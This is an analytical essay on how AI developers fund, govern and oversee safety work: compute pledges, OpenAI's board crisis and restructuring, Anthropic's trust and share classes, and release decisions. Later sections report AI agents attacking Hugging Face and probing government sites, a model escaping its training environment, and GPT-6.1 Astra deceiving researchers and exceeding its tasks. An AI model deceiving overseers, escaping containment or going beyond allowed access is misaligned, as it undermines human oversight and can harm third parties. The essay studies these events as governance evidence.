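The commitments affect what it costs Anthropic to give compute to a risk team. The $70.7 billion due within a year is slightly more than four times the company's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, so Anthropic needs to keep growing to pay for it comfortably. While customers want every chip, each one that goes to long-term research means lost sales. If demand falls short, Anthropic may still have to pay for some capacity it doesn't use, and a risk team could have those idle chips at almost no extra cost. A research programme that relies on spare capacity would therefore grow when business is slow and shrink when it is good, regardless of how much work is needed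 to prepare for more capable models.

Mowshowitz thought that the October filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The wording may reflect how a company talks to investors rather than how it spends its money, but it does suggest that investors would rather see spending grow on things other than safety.

### What counts as safety work

Every figure so far depends on what counts as safety. For example, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that uses 64% of its compute for research that improves capabilities, 4% for other research and 4% for classifiers that look for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. If the company counts the other research as safety, it could honestly report a safety share of 4% of all compute or 6% of research compute. If it also counts the misuse classifiers,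 it could just as honestly report 8% of all compute.

Research that improves both safety and capabilities, such as training from human feedback, is harder to classify. Dean and Larsen would count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This suits their purpose of checking whether a company has slowed down, but it would exclude some of the most widely used safety methods from the safety total. A company describing its own record has an incentive to count the same work as safety. A sensible disclosure would put work with both effects in a separate category and let readers decide how to count it.

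Monitoring raises a similar problem. OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20% in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That matches the percentage in the 2023 pledge, but the pledge was for research on models far beyond the existing ones being monitored, so a company could use a lot of compute for monitoring and almost none for that research.

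Staff with mixed duties can make a merger look better or worse than it is. Suppose a company replaces 25 full-time risk specialists with 50 engineers who each spend one day a week on risk. The number of people involved would double, but the number whose main task is long-term risk would fall from 25 to zero. Full-time equivalents, which would fall from 25 to 10, are the fairest measure, but they depend on engineers recording their time honestly.

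AI agents are making headcounts even less informative. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家 reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers. A count of those reviewers would miss nearly all the checking. Ten researchers with a large budget for agents may now get more done than 50 without one, so compute partly substitutes for staff.

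Some spending takes place outside the company. Rijo notes that Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. Some of those donations may support safety research elsewhere, but the total doesn't show how much. Outside grants can pay for very good research, and academics may be freer to publish it. But grants don't give the company a team that sees its unreleased models or can object to a launch, so they add little to its own capacity to work on long-term risks.

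### A pledge that outsiders could check

OpenAI's 2023 pledge would have been checkable if the company had stated the amount in chip-hours, adjusted for the power of different chips, said how much the team would get each quarter, and named the projects that qualified. It could also have given a percentage, provided it said whether the base was its 2023 stock of computing power or its current total. Any rule setting a minimum share would need the same details. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed such a minimum for transparent safety research, according to Gan.

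Dean and Larsen propose a way to verify the numbers. A company would log every job on its chips, with the hours used and, for research, the person responsible and the code. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into categories. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used. An outside auditor would check the result. Dean and Larsen also want legal consequences for false reports, which could eventually mean including the figures in a company's financial disclosures.

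They believe stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tries to cheat. That may be accurate enough to detect a large shift away from capabilities research. But if the 6% means six percentage points of total compute, the estimate would be too coarse to measure a safety programme that uses only about that much.

A safety pledge is easier to audit than a slowdown because the company is tempted to claim too much safety work, so the auditor can focus on the projects it claims without classifying everything else. The company's total computing power is easier to establish, since a company that rents most of its chips has bills for them.

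The obvious objection is that a detailed breakdown could help competitors guess what a company is training. Judging by Anthropic's July figure, a company can probably release a broad split without revealing much, and the auditor could keep the project list private.

The most revealing addition would be how much compute each risk team requested, received and used. These figures would distinguish teams that executives kept short of compute from teams that didn't need more. Anthropic could include them in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) and later editions, since it has promised to publish the report every year and the first part covers the technical problems of AI safety. Quarterly figures would be better, because an annual report could have missed Superalignment, which lasted ten months.

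## What charters, boards and trusts allow

A risk team that can't get compute from its executives can only appeal to someone with power over those executives. A company's legal documents determine who that is by setting out who can appoint directors, dismiss the chief executive, delay a release, or abolish the body that holds any of these powers. OpenAI and Anthropic have each put a body with a public mission above their executives. OpenAI's board used its strongest power once, when it dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, and it reversed the decision within five days.

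### The removal of Sam Altman

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business at the time. Investors, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had a capped claim on the business's profits but no votes. The nonprofit's board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Any four of them could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval.

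On 17 November 2023 Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that day. They publicly accused Altman of not being consistently candid with the board, but gave no examples.

Nobody had the votes to overrule the board. But Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Sutskever changed his mind and signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The board went through two interim chief executives in three days and then agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry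 Summers joined him.

OpenAI's board had an undisputed right to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, but it could not keep the company running without staff, chips and money, and the people who controlled those preferred Altman. The board might have done better if it had explained its decision publicly in detail and chosen a successor whom the staff respected, though that is a guess.

The evidence is mixed on whether the episode was a contest between safety and profit. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their authority, although Altman's conduct had not obliged them to remove him. Toner later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information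 about OpenAI's safety processes. The two accounts are compatible, because directors who can't rely on what they are told about safety have a safety problem even when no particular model alarms them.

### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI then set out to become a company with ordinary shares. It is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities, so either could have sued to block the change. They negotiated instead, and OpenAI completed it on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft took about 27%, and employees and other investors took the rest. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the Group's directors, so its control doesn't shrink when the company sells more shares.

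The attorneys general obtained several conditions. On safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual balancing rule for a public benefit corporation. OpenAI must warn Delaware's attorney general before it significantly changes its governance. The Foundation also had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors did not sit on the Group's board.

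That last condition reflects how little separated the two boards. At the restructuring, everyone except Zico Kolter sat on both, including Altman. The Foundation's board could in theory dismiss the Group's directors for neglecting the mission, but nearly all of those directors were its own members.

This leaves the attorneys general as the only outside parties who can directly hold OpenAI to the bargain. Their agreement may not be permanent. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price.

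### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, about two weeks after the leaders of Superalignment resigned. Altman was one of its first members. He left that September, when OpenAI turned it into an independent committee under Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members then were D'Angelo, former Sony executive Nicole Seligman, and retired general Paul Nakasone, who had led the National Security Agency.

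Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. He had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, where he helped develop training from human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He had also been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The committee can require extra safeguards, and it can halt a release even if the model passes every threshold in OpenAI's framework, so it can act on risks the framework doesn't cover. Under the 2025 terms, the committee belongs to the Foundation, not to the Group, which sells the models. Its chair can't sit on the Group's board but may attend that board's meetings and see the Group's safety information.

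The chief executive can't overrule the committee. The Foundation's board, which appoints its members, could replace them, but two attorneys general and the press would see it happen. A bigger limitation is that the committee's powers work best on a finished model with a launch date. A company absorbs a risk team through budgets, reporting lines and unfilled vacancies, which the published terms cover much less. The committee could block one unsafe release a year while the company still lost the people who would have found the next problem.

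### Anthropic's trust and its five classes of shares

Anthropic started as a company and later added the five-member Long-Term Benefit Trust to oversee it. The original plan, described in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, was for the trust's power over the board to grow in stages until it could choose a majority. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust has been able to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026.

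When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it kept the trust and added its founders as a second protected group. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
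| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |

These classes took effect around the time of the sale, which Anthropic closed on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). According to the filing, as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), the reason for the founders' share was that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had earlier given a plainer reason, to help protect the founders from outside shareholders.

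*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no say in day-to-day management or strategy. If the trustees thought a planned model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the company against releasing it. If that failed, they could ask the directors they had chosen to intervene, then replace any who refused. Four directors would have to agree to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Every step is lawful, but together the steps could take longer than the six weeks before a launch.

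Before the listing, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, said the trust could also block important decisions, and criticized the secrecy of the rules. Four days later, Anthropic published the trust agreement as an exhibit to its filing.

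Vacancies have weakened the trust more than any clause in its charter. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, so he could have won any vote that split the board along those lines, even though the trust nominally controlled a majority. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

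The trust's existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, and their one-year terms can be renewed without limit. In August 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee and former judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. Still, a rule against owning shares protects independence less if a trustee can go straight from overseeing executives to being one. A waiting period of a year or two would solve most of the problem.

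### An ordinary vote

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish, every quarter, how much compute each of its risk teams requested and received. Holders of 80% of the Class A shares vote for it. All Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so the proposal gets about 40%. The founders vote against it with their single share, which carries the other 50.1%, so it fails by 60 to 40 and would have failed even if every Class A holder had been in favour.

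This can happen only if at least four of the seven founders agree on how to cast their share. If they can't reach a majority, the share is split in the same proportions as the Class A vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The proposal would then pass with 80%. Without a majority among the founders, public shareholders would therefore decide the outcome, at least on that question.

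The founders hold about 57% of the votes, rather than just 50.1%, because they also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Together those shares are roughly a tenth of the company, but they carry around 15% of the Class A votes because about a third of all shares have no vote. The special share would keep the founders in control even if they gave away nearly everything else, and each has pledged to give away 80%.

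The same general vote elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, so the trust and the founders can together fill the whole board. This arrangement protects Anthropic well against the most familiar source of commercial pressure, an impatient shareholder who wants the research budget cut. It doesn't protect against pressure that the founders themselves feel, such as from competitors or compute bills.

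### An attempt to end the trust

Published accounts disagree about how the trust could be ended. Anthropic regarded the trust as an experiment, so from the beginning it let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. The charter in force before the listing had no such override and allowed the trust's shares to become ordinary shares only if the trust agreed. From this, loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement.

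Press reports before the listing put the threshold at 85% of voting power. Suppose that rule still applies, the founders' shares count towards it, and the founders decide that the trust is obstructing a product the company needs. They hold 57% of the votes, so they need another 28 percentage points from the roughly 43 that other Class A holders control, or almost two thirds of those votes. Shareholders who don't vote would in effect count against them. If only three quarters of the outside shares were voted, about 87% of those votes would have to be in favour. That is possible, but the founders would have to make their case in public to many people.

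Under the same rule, outsiders could not end the trust without the founders, since their 49.9% is far short of the required 85%. Amazon and Google couldn't help them, because their shares carry no vote. The two own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, according to Zinner's figures from the final prospectus.

Mowshowitz instead reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them, with no role for public shareholders. His reading probably fits the listed company better than the 85% figure does, because that figure predates both the founders' share and the employees' shares. To overrule the trust, four founders would then have to commit the Class F share, and enough employees would have to vote their Class E shares the same way.

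So the trust's survival in a serious dispute may depend on the staff. Some joined Anthropic because of its mission and would probably side with the trustees, but many have much of their wealth in its shares. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), employees also lose their voting stock if they go to work for a competitor. That rule keeps rivals out of the vote, but it also excludes people who left in protest and joined another AI company. The only comparable event is OpenAI's crisis in 2023, when more than nine in ten employees sided with the chief executive against the nonprofit board.

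The founders' share lapses once their joint company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days, while the trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, though he says it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

### Should investors be able to end a guardian?

Fried uses the term "mission guardians" for bodies like OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust. According to Fortune, he argues in his paper that Anthropic has the better model, because a supermajority of its investors can end the trust. He doesn't think this removes the conflict between a mission and the people who pay for it.

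Investors who can't remove a guardian will look for ways around it, because they bear all of the cost when it blocks a profitable product and the guardian bears none. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board with responsibility for the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever disagreed, and in 2022 it sold the Israeli business to a local licensee who carried on selling there. The independent board objected and sued, but Unilever owned the assets. An open procedure for removing the guardian, with a high threshold, might be better than this kind of workaround, since everyone can see it being used and knows beforehand what it requires.

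It might also make guardians more common. Founders who need billions of dollars can raise the money more easily if investors know they aren't permanently giving up control to five people they don't know.

One objection is that the trust exists for the rare case in which nearly all the investors want something dangerous, and in that case they would have the supermajority needed to override it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) raised this objection while the terms were still private, arguing that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Publication of the agreement answers part of this. No one outside the company can yet point to a decision that the trust forced on unwilling owners, though a trust that works well may seldom need to force one.

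Reaching an 85% voting threshold in a listed company still takes at least a few weeks, and trustees who are about to lose their powers could use that time to tell the public why. For a decision about releasing a model, the delay and public debate might be almost as useful as a veto. The founders and employees could act faster, however.

The listing also raises a problem for Fried's argument. The case for a way out of the trust rests on fairness to investors, who want some protection from trustees with no money at risk. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's public shareholders have no such protection. The power to end the trust belongs to the founders and staff, the people the trust is supposed to check.

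OpenAI's alternative puts public officials in the investors' place. An attorney general has no shares to protect and can go to court, but has many other charities to supervise and little expertise in AI, and may be reluctant to damage one of the state's largest companies. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether the company's insiders or the politicians are more likely to give way first. The November 2023 crisis suggests that insiders can turn on an overseer within days. The attorneys general did win binding conditions from OpenAI, which badly wanted their approval.

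### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of the other large developers has a guardian of this kind, though DeepMind tried to get one. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members it never named. DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would have kept their most powerful technology out of the parent company's sole control. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind has internal safety councils, one of them led by its co-founder Shane Legg, but they advise executives who report to Alphabet's chief executive, so Google could replace DeepMind's head and move 90 of its responsibility staff in August 2026 without asking any outside body.

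Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a little over half of its shareholder votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about three fifths of Meta's. xAI started as a public benefit corporation, dropped that status in 2024, and became part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026.

| Company | Who chooses most of the board | Who could halt a release against the chief executive's wishes | Who could remove that obstacle |
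|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board, under the eye of two attorneys general |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A majority of directors | The trust, by changing its directors; perhaps the founders and employees, by ending the trust |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom Page and Brin have a majority | Alphabet's chief executive or board | Page and Brin |
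| Meta | Zuckerberg | In practice, nobody | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Musk | In practice, nobody | Musk |

Founder control can help long-term work, because an owner whom nobody can dismiss is free to spend money on something that may take ten years to pay off or may never do so. Investors seem to mind this less than one might expect. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that shares in technology companies with unequal voting rights beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market. But this freedom helps a risk team only if the founder wants one. Meta and xAI had the most secure founders of the five companies, yet outsiders could not identify a long-term risk team at either by early 2026.

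### Duties that come from outside

A company can amend its own charter, so obligations it can't amend may be more durable. The most specific of these are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories commit to dividing responsibility for severe risks much as in the three lines of defence model, with oversight by a board committee or another independent body.

Under the Code, the second-line executive who monitors the risks must not also be responsible for activities that create them, such as research and product development. OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety would therefore be an awkward choice for that job. OpenAI could comply by giving the role to someone else at the same level, and it may have done so. Following this division creates only a presumption that a signatory has met the commitment, so a signatory can also try to show that a different arrangement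 works as well. Even so, a company that merges safety into research under one executive now has to explain to a regulator how it meets the commitment.

Signatories promise these people "appropriate resources", including staff, money, information and compute. "Appropriate" is vague, and a company that gives its risk team 1% of its compute could argue that 1% is appropriate. But the promise at least allows a regulator to question what the team gets, and the regulator could ask to see the requests that executives refused.

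OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, but it can choose how to show that it complies.

American law requires less. Directors of a Delaware company must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings its most important risks to their attention. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court applied this rule to Blue Bell, another ice-cream maker, and allowed a shareholder's lawsuit against its directors to go ahead. Listeria in the company's products had killed three people, and the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. Directors of an AI company would find it hard to argue that the danger of their models is less central to their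 business than food safety is to an ice-cream maker's. But the rule mainly requires that a system exist, so directors who receive regular reports and act badly on them are much harder to sue.

The duty to balance profit against a public benefit is weaker still. Only shareholders can enforce it, however much the public stands to lose, and in a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A charity worried about AI could afford that, but a court would probably defer to any balance the directors had considered and written down.

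### Whether a board can know what to stop

These powers are useful only if the people who hold them learn of a problem in time to act. Toner has said that OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. A year later, the board had the authority to dismiss the chief executive but still relied on him for much of what it knew about the company.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model has a dangerous flaw and the company's testers have an 80% chance of finding it. If they find it, several managers edit the summary before it reaches the directors, and there is a 50% chance that it still describes the flaw plainly. Directors who read a plain description have a 75% chance of stopping the launch, so the board stops it 30% of the time. Replacing the directors with people who would always stop the launch after reading a plain description raises that to 40%. Giving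 the original directors direct access to the testers, so that a plain account of the flaw reaches them 90% of the time, raises it from 30% to 54%. In this example, better information does more to stop the launch than firmer directors do, although most public argument about governance is about how firm directors are.

On paper, OpenAI has improved the flow of information since 2023. Kolter can attend the Group's board meetings, and he and Christiano know enough to notice when a test was too easy. But the committee's members have other work, and it still relies heavily on tests that the company's staff run or commission.

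Anthropic's trust is further from the models. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who designed the trust, describes the trustees as "a group of experts in AI and ethics". In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. None of them has made a career of studying how AI systems fail, though a central banker knows a great deal about acting before a crisis is obvious. Christiano had made a career of studying AI failures, but he left the trust in 2024 to work for the US government's AI safety institute.

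A small permanent staff would help both the board and the trust. Ten specialists at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, which Anthropic earned about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. They could read evaluation logs, talk to testers without a manager present, and ask an outside evaluator to repeat a doubtful test. They would need to be good enough to know which questions to ask, but not as good as the company's own researchers. The board or trust would have to appoint them and set their pay, because staff who hope for promotion inside the company would face the same incentives as other employees.

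The objection from the case for integration applies here too. Ten people who don't build models could become another isolated team with strong opinions and outdated knowledge. They might also give directors false confidence or delay safe launches. Short terms and a steady supply of people on leave from research teams would reduce the first danger. As for the other two, directors at large banks have used risk committees and specialist reports since the 2008 financial crisis without taking over management.

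Law provides a second route for information to reach directors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to give employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers, and to share those reports with directors at least once a quarter. This bypasses the managers who edit summaries. It works only if someone who understands the danger is still at the company and willing to report it. A quarterly report could also arrive after the model it concerns has launched.

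## What happened when a risk finding met a launch date

A risk team could have plenty of staff, its own compute and a sympathetic board, and still never change what the company does. Release decisions come closest to measuring whether the team has an effect, because holding back a finished model usually costs the company money. Only a handful of these decisions are public, and most date from 2026.

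### Who signs off a model

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can still halt the release.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision together. They had to share the decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

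If a model's test results come close to a dangerous level of capability, Google DeepMind staff write a plan for dealing with the risk, and one or more councils approve it. The councils include DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, its AGI Safety Council and a Google-wide compliance council. A council is harder to pressure than a single executive, but it is also harder for outsiders to learn who decided what.

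### From fixed limits to written arguments

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version dropped the two lower risk levels, leaving High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release. One rated Critical needs them during development too, since it could do harm without leaving the company. A new clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change publicly and judges that it adds little to the overall risk.

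Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision mostly added to its safety framework. The new version covered models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

Anthropic made the biggest change. Since 2023 it had promised to pause training or hold back a model if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. In version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, it no longer promises to do this regardless of what competitors do. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, in which it argues that the risk from its models is acceptable. Whoever signs off now judges whether that argument is convincing rather than whether a model has crossed a threshold.

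Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode listed the change among reasons to doubt Anthropic. He also complained that a second Anthropic framework had no binding rules for models used only inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended both as necessary for flexibility.

This argument has some merit, because if one careful developer stops alone, the others carry on and it loses whatever influence it had over them. But a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the developer, which is also when a developer with a flexible policy is most likely to carry on. Outsiders could compare a test result with a fixed threshold fairly easily, whereas judging a long argument takes expertise and access. Thresholds have also been changing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new ones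 for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. New thresholds may be better, but they make results from different months harder to compare.

### A week to test GPT-4o

The best-known early case is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that the Preparedness team had about a week to test the model for catastrophic risks, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. According to the Wall Street Journal, safety staff worked 20-hour days, and a fuller analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion.

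OpenAI denied cutting corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. Its published assessment rated the model a medium risk for persuasion, a level its rules allowed. No catastrophe followed, so the episode is evidence more about the process than about the model. OpenAI shortened testing to meet a fixed launch date.

Preparedness was a separate team at the time, with a respected head and a new framework. None of that got it a second week.

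### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to make it generally available. The company's testers had found that the model could discover and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, including the major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, many of them software companies, so they could fix their systems before others had similar tools.

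Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, that this decision did not come from a requirement in its scaling policy. Supporters of version 3 of the policy can take this as evidence that good judgement works without fixed limits. It also means Anthropic hasn't committed to doing the same next time.

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust reportedly had a part in the decision, although they have no direct veto over releases.

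Amodei counts delaying Mythos among the safety steps that cost Anthropic a lot commercially. Mowshowitz agrees that the steps Amodei lists were costly, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company to take them. A shortage of computing power might have been one of those considerations for Mythos. A very large model is expensive to run, so a developer short of chips gives up less by restricting it.

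### Astra and the Critical rating

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is better documented because the company published three accounts of it. Some news coverage conflated two separate events from that summer.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) on its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped some models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

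The other case began when OpenAI tested an unreleased model called Astra. On 6 August, after a few days of internal evaluations and advice from experts, the company concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

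OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first.

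OpenAI had rated Astra Critical by the time it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. It was the first model the company had put at that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI launched it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first for a limited set of organisations, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

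The limited launch came 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the release but gave no original date, so the delay could be anything from a few days to several weeks. It described "great cost and delays" to its research but gave a figure only for the extra monitoring.

OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, according to The Next Web, or about $3 billion over 27 days. If having Astra on sale would have raised revenue by 5%, which is a guess, the wait cost about $150 million in lost sales. The lost research time may have mattered more to the company.

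OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. Instead of halting everything, the company wrote stricter requirements over the following weeks and let work that met them continue. This is arguably consistent with the framework, because OpenAI had not confirmed the Critical rating in early August. But it was a bad time to decide which safeguards were good enough, because a nearly finished model was waiting on the decision.

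The model that came out was apparently much better behaved than the one before. OpenAI built tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, with tempting targets that a model was not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running alignment projects for the improvement, so the August delay can't explain much of it.

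Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the Astra delay may have been the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model's development specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos in April for much the same reason, but OpenAI slowed development as well.

### The autumn pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped again within a month of the launch. On 20 September an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. Hours later it said it had paused training of its latest models.

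*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not resume training until it was confident that it had "additional safeguards". The company set no date, and it would decide for itself whether it had met that condition. It also said it expected to pause again as new problems appeared. In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, which it describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

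Three days after the training pause, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story. According to the Journal's report, as relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. It was also supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

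Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In a statement quoted in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), she explained that the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, but that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The persistence that customers would pay for seems to have been closely related to that behaviour.

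The Wall Street Journal reported a cancellation, while the Associated Press reported a delay. OpenAI's *Safety* page later listed GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol but not GPT-6.1 Astra, so "cancellation" seems more accurate for that version.

In the strongest case of the group, testers found signs of misalignment in a model that was weeks from launch, and the company cancelled the launch before any customer had used the model.

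### The cases side by side

| Case | What turned up | Who found it | Who decided | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Reportedly too persuasive, but only after launch | OpenAI staff | OpenAI's leaders | None | Staff exhaustion; a shortened test |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Could exploit flaws in major software | Anthropic's testers | Anthropic's leaders, with a reported part for the trustees | No general release at launch | Lost sales, amount unknown |
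| OpenAI training, July 2026 | Agents had attacked Hugging Face | Not clear | Not named | Two weeks | Delayed research |
| Astra, August 2026 | Possible Critical cyber capability, later confirmed | Internal evaluators and experts | Not named | Up to 27 days after the announcement | Delayed research and sales; extra monitoring |
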